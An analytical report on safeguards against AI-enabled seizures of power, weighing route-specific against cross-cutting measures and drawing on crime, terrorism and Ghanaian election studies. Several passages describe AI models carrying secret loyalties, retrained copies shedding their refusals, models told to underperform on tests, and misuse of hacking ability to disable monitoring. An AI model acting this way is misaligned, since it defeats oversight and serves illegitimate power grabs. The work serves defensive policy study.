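Defenders can also try to block the conversion of wealth into force. Forethought recommends oversight of any automated factory that could quickly switch to making weapons, whatever its owner built it for. This would make the conversion harder, though it wouldn't stop a company from becoming rich. If conversion is difficult without such factories, this narrow rule could be worth a lot.

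### What would refute the view

The sceptical view would be wrong if most of the people who could seize power had only one good route. Researchers could check this by comparing what each kind of actor controls with what each route requires. They would have to repeat this as AI improves, because a route that is closed to a general today may open later.

Experiments could test how much AI advice helps someone find another method after one is blocked. Forethought already recommends that AI companies appoint a team to try to break into restricted models and plant secret loyalties. The company could close the first method that works, let the team use an AI adviser, and record how often the team finds another method, how long this takes and how often monitors catch it. If the team's chance of success fell by more than half, the block would have removed more risk than it redirected. This would be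 good evidence about methods inside a company, but little evidence about whether a blocked executive would turn to politics or the army.

Historical evidence could fill part of that gap. If people who lost one way of seizing power mostly gave up, or tried another and did much worse, a block would be worth far more than the sceptic believes. The sceptic's view requires *s* × *q2* to be close to *q1* in the earlier formula. A few famous plotters who switched and succeeded wouldn't establish this, because it depends on the proportion who switch and how well they then do.

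The claim that risk moves between actors needs separate evidence. It would look much weaker if governments had closely supervised other powerful industries for decades without officials using that authority against their opponents.

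## The view that one safeguard can cover many routes

Supporters of cross-cutting safeguards argue that a block can hinder several routes at once if it acts on something they share, whereas the sceptical argument assumes that blocking one route leaves the others as good as before. All the routes use AI to do work that once took many people, so somebody who changes routes still needs chips, a capable model and a system that will carry out the orders. Suppose an AI company trains its models to refuse any part in an illegitimate seizure of power. A chief executive then couldn't get their help with a secret loyalty, hacking the army's drones or designing a private force. The models would also refuse to suggest another plan, and easily available AI advice was one of the sceptic's main reasons for expecting people to switch.

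A defender who relies on a safeguard that covers many routes doesn't have to guess who will try to seize power, or how. This is a large advantage when nobody has yet seen an attempt.

### What each route needs

The strength of the reply depends on how much the routes share. In the table below, an enabler is essential if the route would probably fail without it, helpful if it improves the chance of success, and unnecessary if the route works about as well without it. "Compute" and "model access" refer to access beyond what an ordinary customer can get. The ratings are judgements based mainly on how Forethought describes the routes.

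| Route | Compute | Model access | AI obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider control of models | Helpful: altering a model takes less compute than building one, but a large training run may hide a loyalty better | Essential: the insider has to alter the models before other people use them | Essential: if AI systems refuse, the insider needs human engineers, who might talk |
| Misuse of executive office | Helpful: replacing more officials or watching more people takes more chips | Helpful: superhuman strategic advice would be useful, but less advanced systems can do much of the work | Essential: systems that refuse unlawful orders would restrain a ruler much as officials do now |
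| Military automation | Helpful: a plotter needs it to design weapons or find software flaws quickly, but not to give orders | Helpful: hacking and a secret build-up depend on it, but a flawed command structure does not | Essential: either the machines or the AI that hacks them must take part in an illegal attack |
| Economic dominance | Essential: the owner has to run far more AI workers than anybody else | Essential: rivals with equally good models could catch up | Unnecessary: buying chips and building factories breaks no law |

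Three routes require AI obedience, two require model access and one requires compute. Obedience therefore looks like the best single target, but a safeguard on it would not cover economic dominance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a company or country with a temporary lead in AI might make it permanent by filing patents on an unprecedented scale or by shaping regulation in its favour. An AI system that strictly followed the law could help with both.

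The rating for model access under executive misuse rests partly on *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), which compares AI systems under different kinds of government. The features that helped authoritarian rule included pooled personal data, gaps in oversight and overreliance on automation. None of them required especially advanced or accurate AI. A president might therefore move far toward authoritarian rule using systems that many suppliers sell. Presidents have also dismantled democracies without AI, and no safeguard on an AI enabler would stop them from doing so again.

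### Blocking a row and acting on a column

A route-specific safeguard blocks the route in one row of the table and leaves the other routes unchanged, so its value depends heavily on s, the share of blocked people who switch to another route.

A safeguard that acts on a column makes both the preferred route and its alternatives harder. If it reduces the chance of success on every route by the same proportion, the best route is still the best, and nobody gains by switching. The safeguard's value then doesn't depend on s, which is probably the hardest number in the earlier formula to estimate. Real columns are less uniform, because an enabler may be essential on one route and only helpful on another, and the best route that the safeguard misses still limits what it can achieve.

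Defenders can also act on some columns by spreading a resource more widely. Compute and model access are dangerous mainly when one actor has much more of them than everybody else. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that legislatures, courts and investigative journalists should have excellent AI systems, so that the executive branch isn't the only part of the system to benefit. Spreading AI obedience would be a bad idea, because it would give more people a workforce willing to break the law.

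Model access is less of a single column than the table suggests. Forethought recommends a different policy for each dangerous capability:

- Several government bodies should oversee military capabilities, which should not spread widely.
- The people who secure critical systems should get cyber capabilities before anybody else does.
- Employees and auditors should share the AI research capabilities that somebody could use to hide a secret loyalty.
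- The public should usually have access to strategic capabilities, such as political planning and forecasting.

A defender who works on model access therefore has to get at least four policies right. Giving everyone access to strategic advice from AI, for example, would do little about a general who alone has access to an AI with superhuman hacking skills.

### How much of the known toolkit is shared

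Forethought lists eight candidate rules for the use of AI and names the path to a coup that each is meant to prevent, which allows a rough test of this view. The last column of this table adds other routes that each rule would probably obstruct.

| Rule | Path that Forethought names | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems follow the law | Cross-cutting | Obstructs any route that needs AI to commit a crime |
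| Many people share general intellectual and strategic capabilities | Cross-cutting | Obstructs any route that relies on exclusive advice |
| No individual controls enough military AI for a coup | Flawed command structure | None obvious |
| AI systems refuse to help anyone evade an AI project's security or plant secret loyalties | Secret loyalties in military AI | Obstructs insider control in general |
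| Militaries develop their AI with several providers' systems | Secret loyalties in military AI | Makes hacking harder, because fewer systems share the same flaws |
| Defenders use powerful cyber capabilities to secure critical systems | Hacking of military AI | Makes tampering with models harder |
| Governments oversee AI weapons development | Secret build-up of military force | Makes it harder to turn wealth into force |
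| Government AI does not serve partisan interests | Conventional coups and backsliding | None obvious |

Forethought ties six of the eight rules to a particular path. Five of those six concern military AI, and none is aimed mainly at economic dominance. But four of the six would also obstruct another path, so only two seem to work on a single path. Those four therefore support the idea that one safeguard can cover many routes, as do the two rules that Forethought doesn't tie to a particular path.

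The broad rules also have gaps that narrower rules must fill. Forethought notes that planting a secret loyalty may not be illegal, so an AI system that merely follows the law might help with it. That is why there is a separate rule against it.

Rules are also only one of Forethought's three classes of safeguard. Another is technical measures to enforce the rules, some of which are broad. For example, a company that trains its models to refuse harmful requests and monitors how people use them can enforce many different rules with the same methods. The remaining class gives more people the information and authority to stop a coup, and most of the safeguards in it cover many routes.

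The best example is the advice not to put all of a country's advanced AI development into one project. Nobody outside such a project would have the expertise to check its models for secret loyalties. Its leaders could keep the best capabilities for themselves, with no competitor to push them into selling access. The government and the army would also depend on one supplier, so a single flaw could expose all their systems. Keeping several projects going would therefore make it harder to seize power through insider control, executive misuse or military automation. However, a single project might face less pressure to race and might protect its models better from foreign spies.

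More of the safeguards cover more than one route, then, than the labels on the eight rules suggest. But counting them can't show which matter most, because one narrow rule that works could be worth more than several broad ones that nobody enforces.

### Three mechanisms behind the routes

Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, a call for grant applications that closed in July 2026, sorts the danger by mechanism instead of by route. It describes three:

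- Replacement of people: AI takes over the jobs of soldiers, officials, judges and employees whose cooperation a would-be ruler used to need.
- Exclusive access: the people in command of AI keep its most advanced capabilities for themselves and entrench their control over its most important uses.
- Singular loyalties: models obey the law only when that helps the person or small group they serve.

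Exclusive access is close to model access, and a singular loyalty is a particularly dangerous form of AI obedience. The table of routes leaves out the loss of human discretion when AI replaces people. A law-following AI system in an election office would refuse to falsify the count, but a human official might also resign over a lawful but alarming order, or carry it out so slowly that others had time to object. Keeping people in some jobs could therefore protect a country where law-following AI wouldn't, on any route that depends on those jobs.

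Longview Philanthropy asks for "targeted" proposals, by which it means work on a specific mechanism or a defence against one. Each of its mechanisms serves several routes, so a proposal that targets one mechanism can still apply to several routes.

Of the twelve areas that Longview wanted to fund, law-following AI, tools that help citizens understand events, and more compute in allied democracies would each act on several routes. Work on autonomous weapons would act mainly on one. A funder can support both kinds of work, but a researcher or official with time for only one project has to choose.

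### Public understanding as a fourth enabler

Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that it was too early to be confident about priorities, but tentatively favoured measures that would help in several scenarios. One reason was uncertainty about which threat matters most. In a December 2025 forum post, *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar observed that people often work on only one of three threats: deliberate power grabs, governments that no longer depend on their citizens economically, and the gradual loss of human influence. This is fine if the three are about equally important, but if one matters far more than the others and nobody knows which, a measure that helps with all of them is safer. Hadshar suggested transparency about who uses which AI capabilities, and with how much compute.

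If forced to choose one area, Hadshar would pick what people in the field call epistemics, the public's ability to understand what is happening and respond to it. Public confusion could count as a fourth shared enabler. An insider needs outsiders not to notice what the models are doing, and a president needs voters and judges to accept each step as normal. Coup plotters need soldiers to believe the outcome is already settled. A company outgrowing its own country needs the government to react too late.

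Hadshar set out the case more fully in *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration* (April 2026), a short note that deliberately gives only one side. It begins with two points from history: control of information has mattered a great deal in coups, and some research finds that free expression and civil society usually suffer first when a democracy decays. Other scholars think the courts tend to suffer first.

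The note then describes a hypothetical world in which everybody correctly understands their own interests. Populist presidents, like the one in Venezuela, would find it harder to win a majority for removing checks on their office, and so would strong parties, like the one in Hungary, that wanted to remove checks through the legislature. Courts and legislatures respond to public opinion, so they would probably resist more. For instance, if voters saw that a better-funded Congress was good for them, Congress would be more likely to vote itself the money.

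Not everyone would need to be so well informed. Hadshar thinks it could be enough for journalists to have AI that searches public information, or for a few key decision-makers to have better forecasts. Forethought describes the tools in a series of design sketches, and some would trace where a claim came from or track how reliable a source has been. Developers could start building them without waiting for a new law.

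The note's last argument is that many safeguards could fail together. Many depend on government or on the policies of AI companies, and a hostile political climate could defeat all of those at once. Tools for public understanding might survive it, so they would make a set of safeguards more robust even if they were no better than the others individually.

There are good reasons to doubt this view, some of them from Hadshar. Even if the public were informed, an executive might undermine a democracy by being strong enough to ignore the public, or by making a private deal with other powerful people. People might also understand the danger and accept it. Hadshar worries that AI could make so much money that its owners could buy off those who would otherwise oppose them.

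Understanding is also useful only while people can act on it. Hadshar expects strikes to become ineffective once people no longer have jobs, and human resistance to be hopeless against a fully automated army. Public understanding would therefore have to lead people to keep or build other safeguards early on. In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar similarly suggests there may be an early point of no return, after which a confused society loses every other contest too.

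The evidence that AI will make the public more confused is mixed. Hadshar's interviewer at 80,000 Hours cited a study in which most people still got their news from trusted mainstream sources and were harder to mislead than many had feared. Hadshar replied that people will increasingly rely on AI systems to filter the world for them, and that the information reaching judges and journalists may matter more than what the general public reads. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) also warns that AI endangers society's ability to form accurate beliefs, while *AI for epistemics* (2026) allows that AI could leave public understanding either better or worse than it has ever been. Hadshar found surprisingly little analysis of how deliberate interference would work in practice or how to stop it.

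Public confusion would probably be "helpful" in all four rows of the table, but essential only where a plan needs secrecy or consent. So protecting public understanding is the broadest of the candidate safeguards, but also one of the least direct. Hadshar likewise concludes in a profile for 80,000 Hours that interfering with public understanding probably wouldn't produce an extreme concentration of power by itself.

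### Acting on the last stage

The shared enablers discussed so far are things someone needs to take power. Stead and Hobbs divide extreme AI-driven power concentration into three stages, which suggests another place to act. An actor acquires power with the help of AI, uses it to disempower most people, and then entrenches the result so that nobody can reverse it. By their definition, a scenario must include all three stages.

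The routes have much in common at the beginning, where unequal access to models and hardware gives a few people an advantage. They differ most in the middle, since a ruler might disempower people through a coup, mass unemployment, surveillance or control of information. They converge again at the end, because every new ruler has to prevent a reversal. Stead and Hobbs list several ways in which AI could help with this:

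- The leader no longer needs a coalition of generals, officials or executives.
- People have no labour or military service to withhold.
- A lead in AI keeps growing, so no rival can catch up.
- AI systems preserve the ruler's values after the ruler's death.
- Society can't function without the ruler's AI systems.

A safeguard against entrenchment would reduce the harm from a successful power grab, whichever route the person took, though it wouldn't prevent the power grab itself. If it halved that harm on every route, it would halve the expected harm even if everybody switched routes when blocked, and even if the successful route was one no defender had thought of. It might also discourage some attempts, since power that won't last is less attractive.

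A ruler who has reached this stage can dismantle most safeguards inside the country, but those outside it are more likely to survive. Hadshar pointed out to 80,000 Hours that other powers conquered Nazi Germany, and that the Soviet Union fell partly because it was in visible competition with countries that ran things differently. A ruler who controlled the whole world would face neither danger. Longview's proposal to build more compute in allied democracies could help, because it would leave other countries able to compete with a captured one. It would also make an overwhelming lead harder to gain, so it acts on the first stage as well as the last.

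### When broad safeguards are weak

A safeguard that applies to every route may help only a little on each, and a critic could say that such a "cross-cutting" safeguard decisively blocks none of them. Auditors who look for secret loyalties know what they want to find, while an AI system told generally to follow the law has to interpret that instruction in thousands of situations that nobody foresaw.

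The example with four routes shows how strong the broad safeguard has to be. Closing insider control completely leaves a risk of s × 3.5%. A safeguard that reduces the chance of success on every route by a fraction f leaves (1 − f) × 4.0%. The two are equally good when

f = 1 − 0.875 × s

If everyone who is blocked switches to another route, reducing every route by 12.5% is as good as closing insider control. If half of them switch, the reduction has to be about 56%, and if nobody switches, it has to be 100%. These figures assume that the broad safeguard doesn't persuade anyone to give up, which favours the narrow one. A small reduction on every route can therefore be enough if nearly everybody switches, as the sceptic assumes. If most blocked people give up instead, the critic is right to prefer closing one route completely.

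Weak safeguards can also add up. Three that each reduce the chance of success on every route by 20% would together reduce it by about 49% if they fail independently. Safeguards on AI obedience may not, because a model's refusals to break the law, plant secret loyalties and hack military systems may all depend on the same training. Forethought warns that technical staff often retrain models for research, and that any retraining could produce a model that ignores its original rules. A chief executive who obtained such a copy would get past all three refusals.

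If a defender relies on law-following AI to close three routes, one person who gets around that safeguard might reopen all three. Some apparently narrow measures are valuable because they guard against this. Hadshar gives alignment audits as an example of a safeguard against particular kinds of power grab, but a company also needs them to check that its models really follow the law, since somebody could train a model to appear law-abiding while it secretly served someone else. Requiring several people to approve any use of an unrestricted model also makes it harder for one person to get around the safeguard.

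## The view that narrow safeguards pay even if some people switch

Some people accept that blocked plotters may switch routes but still expect route-specific safeguards to keep much of their value. How much value remains depends heavily on how many plotters give up instead of switching. In the four-route example, blocking insider control is worth half a percentage point if every blocked plotter switches, but 2.25 points if half of them give up.

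### People who wait for an opening

The main argument for this view is Forethought's suggestion that many of the people who could seize power are opportunists. Someone might gain exclusive control of a dangerous AI capability without seeking it, or notice that planting a secret loyalty would be easy. Removing such opportunities might prevent most attempts, even if a determined person could defeat the safeguards.

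In a footnote's example, a leader with no plan to seize power consults a superintelligent model that will help with anything. The leader learns from the model that a coup would best serve the leader's goals, and gets a plan that allows plausible denial of serious wrongdoing. With access only to a restricted model, the leader might never have considered a coup. In an April 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson had the impression that employees at leading AI companies could get hold of an unrestricted model fairly easily and use it without monitoring. Davidson would reserve such models for tests.

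The example is hypothetical, and the footnote contains no evidence about how many real leaders resemble the one in the example, so it is a guess that most attempts would come from opportunists.

Davidson's interviews give some further reasons to believe this view. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that the most realistic danger is an executive who doesn't plan a power grab from the outset but keeps doing whatever helps with the next goal, gaining a little power each time. On AXRP, Davidson thought it quite likely that company leaders would use AI to increase their influence in small ways. As an example, Davidson said Elon Musk had altered the chatbot Grok's instructions so that it promoted political views Musk liked. Planting a secret loyalty would be much more egregious, and some leaders might never go that far.

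Historical research weakly supports this view. An analysis of 150 countries over four decades, published by LSE, found that the armed forces' existing influence in government was by far the strongest predictor of coup risk. This fits the idea that opportunity matters, but officers who already have some political power may also want more of it.

However, gradual ambition makes safeguards harder to design. Someone who gains power through many small, legal moves may never need an obvious opportunity that a safeguard could block. Someone could also split a request for help with a secret loyalty into parts that each look harmless. Finnveden has suggested using an AI system to search many conversations over a long period for such patterns.

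Opportunists might also learn from the people trying to stop them. 80,000 Hours warns that publicising ways to seize power could give ambitious people ideas, or persuade them to act before their rivals do. Working on audits and transparency carries less of this risk than writing detailed accounts of how a power grab might succeed.

### Deterrence, delay and exposure

A narrow safeguard can also reduce the risk from people who do look for another route, because if the next-best route is worse, fewer of them may think an attempt is worth the danger. For example, Forethought tentatively suggests a rule that fully autonomous weapons must never fire on a country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any insurrection at home. A president who had counted on autonomous weapons would have to win over soldiers, and might decide not to try.

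A block can be worth considerably more if it also deters attempts. Suppose blocking insider control lowers the chance of an attempt from 10% to 8%. The remaining risk is 8% × 35%, or 2.8%, so the block is worth 1.2 percentage points instead of the half a point calculated earlier, even though everyone who still makes an attempt switches routes. But a safeguard can only deter people who know about it. The hidden sensors near Yuma, for example, would not have discouraged anyone from setting out.

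The time lost in switching can also use up a short lead. Suppose an AI company is nine months ahead of its rivals, and its chief executive spends three of those months discovering that the auditors will catch a secret loyalty. A secret military build-up that takes eight months would then finish two months after a rival had caught up. This protection is weaker if the company can extend its lead, which Forethought mentions it could do by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging their projects.

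A delay of a few months could matter most when superhuman AI first appears. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that events could go either way in that period. If AI systems with strong restrictions become standard, they could help stop anyone from obtaining an unrestricted one, so a plotter who was delayed until then might have no route left.

Switching is also more likely to expose a plotter if the new route is longer or more public than the old one. A chief executive who can't corrupt a model and turns to politics has to win over officials and voters while journalists and opponents watch. Those watching may still fail to stop the plotter. Davidson recalled on AXRP that opponents of Venezuela's head of state jailed the leader for a while, but the leader got out, won re-election and became an autocrat.

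Defenders could block the quietest routes first, so that anybody who switches has to act more openly. Blocking a public route might push people towards a secret one. Exposure may become less likely as AI improves. Forethought expects that today other people would notice a private army and shut it down long before it could challenge a national one, but automated factories would have no workers to raise the alarm. A leader could also tell a secretly loyal model to do badly on tests, so that outsiders underestimate it.

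### Weak alone, useful together

Even someone who expects everyone to switch can have good reason to fund several narrow safeguards at once. Suppose one safeguard halves the chance of success through insider control, another does the same for executive misuse, and a third does so for military automation. The safeguard against insider control lowers the risk from 4.0% to 3.5% on its own. Either of the others would achieve nothing alone, because insider control would still be the best route. All three together leave no route with more than a 20% chance of success, so the risk falls to 2.0%. A funder who assessed each proposal separately would therefore see only a quarter of their combined value. The set must cover every good route, however.

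Some narrow safeguards also protect the others. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that by seriously misusing a model's hacking abilities just once, someone might be able to break into the company's systems and disable its monitoring. A company therefore needs to watch how people use those abilities from the earliest tests of a new model.

Longview Philanthropy's 2026 call for proposals suggests what a full set of safeguards might include. The table sorts the call's twelve priority areas by whether each would mainly obstruct one family of routes or several. The classification is a judgement, and some areas could go in either group.

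| Priority area | Kind | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational research | Cross-cutting | Helps people choose and design safeguards |
| Situation monitoring | Cross-cutting | Reveals secret deals and unusual uses of AI |
| AI integrity and secret loyalties | Route-specific | Obstructs insider control |
| Frontier company policies | Cross-cutting | Limits what companies build for themselves, governments and armies |
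| Law-following AI | Cross-cutting | Makes AI systems refuse illegal orders |
| Oversight of AI in government | Route-specific | Obstructs executive misuse |
| Preventing misuse of autonomous weapons | Route-specific | Obstructs military automation |
| Protection against mass surveillance | Route-specific | Obstructs executive misuse |
| Political economy | Route-specific | Reduces the political danger from concentrated wealth |
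| AI tools for citizens | Cross-cutting | Helps people notice and resist an attempt |
| Compute in democracies | Cross-cutting | Makes an overwhelming lead harder to gain |
| Field-building | Cross-cutting | Brings more people into the work |

The five route-specific areas cover all four families of route. Of the seven cross-cutting areas, foundational research and field-building help block routes only by supporting other work. Secret loyalties is the hardest area to place, because the same research would also help protect military systems.

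Longview expected a typical grant to be $100,000 to $2 million a year and last 6 to 18 months. One such grant in each of the five route-specific areas would cost $500,000 to $10 million a year in total. The only public funding round that 80,000 Hours knew of in September 2025 was worth $4 million. Longview also offered individuals career funding, typically for about three months, to develop skills or move into the field.

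Longview was willing to consider larger renewals for projects that showed evidence of success. For a narrow safeguard, the fairest early evidence is that the route it targets has become harder to use, because the total risk may hardly change until other safeguards are in place.

### What the work is worth

No published estimate of the cost-effectiveness of work against AI-enabled power grabs appears to account for displacement. 80,000 Hours considers it hard to tell how tractable the problem is, because so few people have tried to solve it.

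The nearest equivalent is *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research about catastrophic risk from AI in general. US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it could be worthwhile, depending on how effective the spending is. By the paper's estimate, the US response to Covid-19 cost about 4% of GDP, against a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

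This method doesn't transfer easily to power grabs. A new dictator might kill few people and still do enormous harm, so counting the value of lives saved would leave out much of that harm. An estimate for narrow safeguards would also have to subtract the risk that shifts to other routes, and nobody has good figures for that.

As a rough break-even calculation, suppose a country would pay $1 trillion (an invented figure) to avoid a power grab that was otherwise certain to happen. A $2 million grant is then worthwhile if it lowers the total risk by at least two in a million. If switching cancels 90% of the benefit, the grant has to lower the risk from its own route by twenty in a million, which is still very little. Switching may therefore matter more for deciding which safeguards to fund first than for deciding whether to fund them at all. A bigger worry is that a grant might not reduce the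 risk from any route.

### Determined people

Opportunists may make most of the attempts but pose less than half of the danger. Suppose they make 80% of attempts and succeed 10% of the time, while determined people make the other 20% and succeed 60% of the time. A safeguard that stopped all of the opportunists, but only them, would prevent 80% of attempts but only 40% of successful power grabs. Determined people might also be worse rulers. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that people who choose to seize power are unusually likely to be psychopathic, narcissistic or sadistic. This may be especially true of those who persist after a setback.

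Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, asked why leaders already considering a power grab wouldn't undermine their company's internal controls from the beginning, or keep them only for show. The companies with real controls might then be the ones that never needed them.

Davidson was more optimistic, because leaders who might become dangerous later could still accept controls now. Controls on how staff use a model also protect it from foreign spies, and a company would find it hard to explain why its most senior people should be exempt. If enough companies adopted these controls, they could become legal requirements for the rest. Forethought similarly argues that powerful people in general have reason to support protections while they don't yet know which of them will be able to seize power.

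Wiblin added that companies should introduce the controls while they still employ thousands of researchers, because many people would then notice if the controls were removed. By the time AI systems do almost all the work, only five people may be left to notice.

Early controls are therefore most useful against somebody whose ambition grows later, and protect much less against a leader who is already determined and has nobody close by who is willing to object. Wiblin also raised the worry that there could be too many opportunities to block them all. Davidson recommends many narrow safeguards, but here he answered with a broad one, which is to have AI systems that refuse to help anybody seize power illegitimately.

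## Do people switch when a route is blocked? Evidence from crime, terrorism, coups and elections

No one has yet observed how a would-be ruler responds when a safeguard blocks one route to an AI-enabled power grab. But researchers have studied similar situations, including how burglars respond to better locks on a housing estate, hijackers to metal detectors in airports, party workers to election observers, and soldiers to a rival force set up by their ruler.

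If one kind of attempt becomes rarer and another more common, that doesn't prove anyone switched. In a switch, the same people or organisation are behind both kinds. The increase also has to come after the block, be largest where the block applies, and not be explained by something else. Most of the studies below meet only some of these conditions.

### Ordinary crime

Situational crime prevention makes particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding, for instance with locks, lighting or cameras. Critics have long objected that it only moves crime around. In 2009 Guerette and Bowers tested this objection by reviewing more than 200 evaluations. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, 102 of them had looked for displacement or for diffusion of benefits, in which a measure also reduces crimes it was not aimed at. These evaluations contained 574 separate checks, each coded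 independently by two reviewers, who found signs of displacement in 26% and signs of diffusion in 27%. Where displacement occurred, it tended to be smaller than the reduction in the targeted crime.

The 26% doesn't estimate *s*, the share of blocked people who switch, because a check counted as displacement whether two burglaries or two hundred had moved. The reviewers asked only whether the results were "consistent with" displacement, and about half of the original evaluations hadn't looked for it. An evaluator who counts burglaries in the next street will also miss a burglar who takes up fraud in another city. The finding that displacement is usually smaller than the gain is more useful. It means that *s* × *q2* was usually below *q1*, so the typical measure was worth having.

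A later review, *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011), reached a similar conclusion about policing. It combined evaluations of police work concentrated on small areas. On average, crime fell in those areas and did not rise significantly nearby.

On the Kirkholt public housing estate in England, only some houses received extra protection, but burglaries fell across the whole estate. Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, suggest that protection can spill over like this because offenders don't know how far the extra risk extends and may exaggerate how much less rewarding a crime has become.

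Many of these offenders had little invested in a particular crime and could go home instead. So the results support the opportunism argument where it applies, but we can't tell from them how many would-be rulers are opportunists.

### Hijackers and metal detectors

Terrorist organisations are a harder test, because they have political aims and will often accept great risks. The economist Walter Enders reasoned that they would economise on scarce resources much as a business does, so they would switch to similar kinds of attack if one kind required more resources. An earlier study by William Landes had found far fewer hijackings after American airports installed metal detectors in 1973. Enders and Todd Sandler wanted to know what had happened to other kinds of attack.

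Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, used quarterly counts of attacks by transnational terrorists from 1968 to 1988. Their statistical model predicted the number of each kind of attack from the recent numbers of all kinds. They then tested whether the pattern changed when governments introduced any of six policies, including metal detectors at airports. After airports installed the detectors, hijackings fell, but there were more kidnappings, assassinations and "barricade missions", in which attackers occupy a building and hold hostages there.

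However, incidents involving diplomats fell along with hijackings. Enders and Sandler found that some kinds of attack were substitutes, so one rose when another became harder, while others were complements, which rose and fell together. Blocking one kind of attack can therefore cause displacement and diffusion at the same time.

The new attacks may also do more harm than the old ones. Sandler concluded that when terrorists bypassed well-protected buildings and attacked people instead, there were fewer recorded incidents but greater harm to people. In the earlier formula with harms, *h2* is larger than *h1* in this case. Counting only attempts would therefore overstate how well the policy had worked.

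This is good evidence of substitution between methods, but it comes from totals, which can't show whether the groups that gave up hijacking carried out the extra kidnappings. Metal detectors were also not assigned to airports at random, so other events of the 1970s might explain part of the change. Public Safety Canada, summarising a systematic review of counterterrorism research, reported an almost complete lack of high-quality evaluations and said only that there "may" be a substitution effect. The US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions rates airport screening "Promising" for reducing hijackings, which is narrower than reducing terrorism overall.

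Metal detectors make one kind of attack harder. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) describes two other things a government can do: destroy a terrorist group's assets, or make nonviolent action easier. Destroying assets resembles acting on an enabler shared by many routes to a power grab, since the group needs money and weapons for most kinds of attack. Making nonviolent action easier gives the group an alternative that the government would prefer. For a president considering a power grab, the equivalent might be a fair chance of winning the next election, or of retiring without going to prison.

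### Election observers in Ghana

The clearest evidence of switching comes from an experiment on voter registration in Ghana in 2008. A party that plans to stuff ballot boxes first needs extra names on the register, or turnout will look suspiciously high. The Electoral Commission expected 800,000 new voters that year and registered nearly 2 million, although some had lost their cards and registered again by mistake. The parties drove supporters to registration centres in vans and buses. Giving false information could lead to a year in prison, but the authorities almost never prosecuted anyone.

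For *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?* (2012), Ichino and Schündeln worked with a coalition of Ghanaian civil society groups that was sending observers to the centres. They put constituencies with similar past results in groups of three and randomly picked one from each group to receive observers, which gave 13 with observers and 26 without. Within those 13, they randomly chose about a quarter of the electoral areas for unannounced visits. The experiment covered 868 areas in all. Randomising twice let them separate the effect in the areas chosen for visits from the effect on neighbouring areas and on the constituency as a whole.

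Between 2004 and 2008, the number of registered voters grew by an average of about 26% per area. The observers changed this growth in three ways:

- In an area chosen for visits, growth was 3.5 percentage points lower than in other areas of the same constituency.
- For each chosen area within 5 km, growth was 2.7 points higher.
- Across constituencies with observers, growth was 4.1 points lower than in constituencies without them, although the evidence for this is statistically weaker (p = 0.086).

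The increase near observers is consistent with party workers phoning ahead and sending the bus somewhere else. It was larger at shorter distances, which fits the cost of driving. Ichino and Schündeln also considered whether observers had made officials stricter. In a later survey, about 60% of officials in observed areas said that staff had asked people for identification, against 56% in unobserved areas, so strictness probably explains little. It also wouldn't explain why registrations rose nearby.

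Displacement seems to have cancelled much of the benefit. An area chosen for visits had about three others within 5 km, and if they were of similar size, a rise of 2.7 points in each would more than offset a fall of 3.5 points in one. The observers still produced a net reduction because registrations also fell across the constituency, perhaps because the parties believed someone was watching all of it. Ichino and Schündeln estimate this reduction at 4,600 registrations in the 13 constituencies, less than 1% of the voters already on the register there.

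When Ichino and Schündeln left neighbouring areas out of their model, they could not detect any effect of observers, so a simpler study would have missed all this. Even the full experiment measured all growth in the register, some of which was legitimate, and it could detect only registration fraud that moved to another place. If a party had given up on registration fraud and bribed a counting official instead, that would have looked like a success for the observers.

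In *Electoral fraud or violence* (2019), Joseph Asunka, Sarah Brierley and colleagues studied the effect of observers at polling stations during Ghana's 2012 elections. Fraud and violence both fell at the stations with observers. In areas that one party dominated, the party used its local network to move fraud to stations without observers. In competitive areas, activists moved violence to unobserved stations, which takes less organisation than moving fraud. The experiment shows that each kind of misconduct moved to other stations when the party had the means to move it. It doesn't show that people who couldn't cheat became violent, since violence also fell where the observers were.

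The research network EGAP considers the observers a net benefit. Even in districts where most stations had observers, overvoting (more votes than registered voters) rose only 13% as a result of relocation. In competitive districts, fraud also fell at unobserved stations, but in party strongholds it rose a great deal at those stations. The same safeguard therefore reduced fraud at unobserved stations in some districts (diffusion) and moved fraud to them in others (displacement), depending on how well organised the blocked party was locally.

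### Soldiers who face a rival force

Rulers who fear a coup often create presidential guards, secret police or militias outside the army's chain of command. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin 2018) used case studies and data on such forces in 110 countries over fifty years. It found that coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced, but that soldiers attempted them just as often. Creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year.

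Most of the soldiers seem to have had no better route than the one the ruler had made harder, so they used it anyway. In the earlier formula, the safeguard lowered *q1* and either left *a*, the chance of an attempt, unchanged or raised it slightly. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a coup attempt, and an attempt has a 50% chance of success. If a new guard lowers the chance of success to 30% but resentment in the army raises the chance of an attempt to 15%, the risk of a successful coup falls only from 5% to 4.5%, while the risk of a failed coup roughly doubles.

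A failed coup can do harm in itself. De Bruin found that a rival force makes a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, a review of De Bruin's 2020 book, gives the example of the Dominican Republic, where a coup in 1963 was bloodless and one in 1965 led to civil war.

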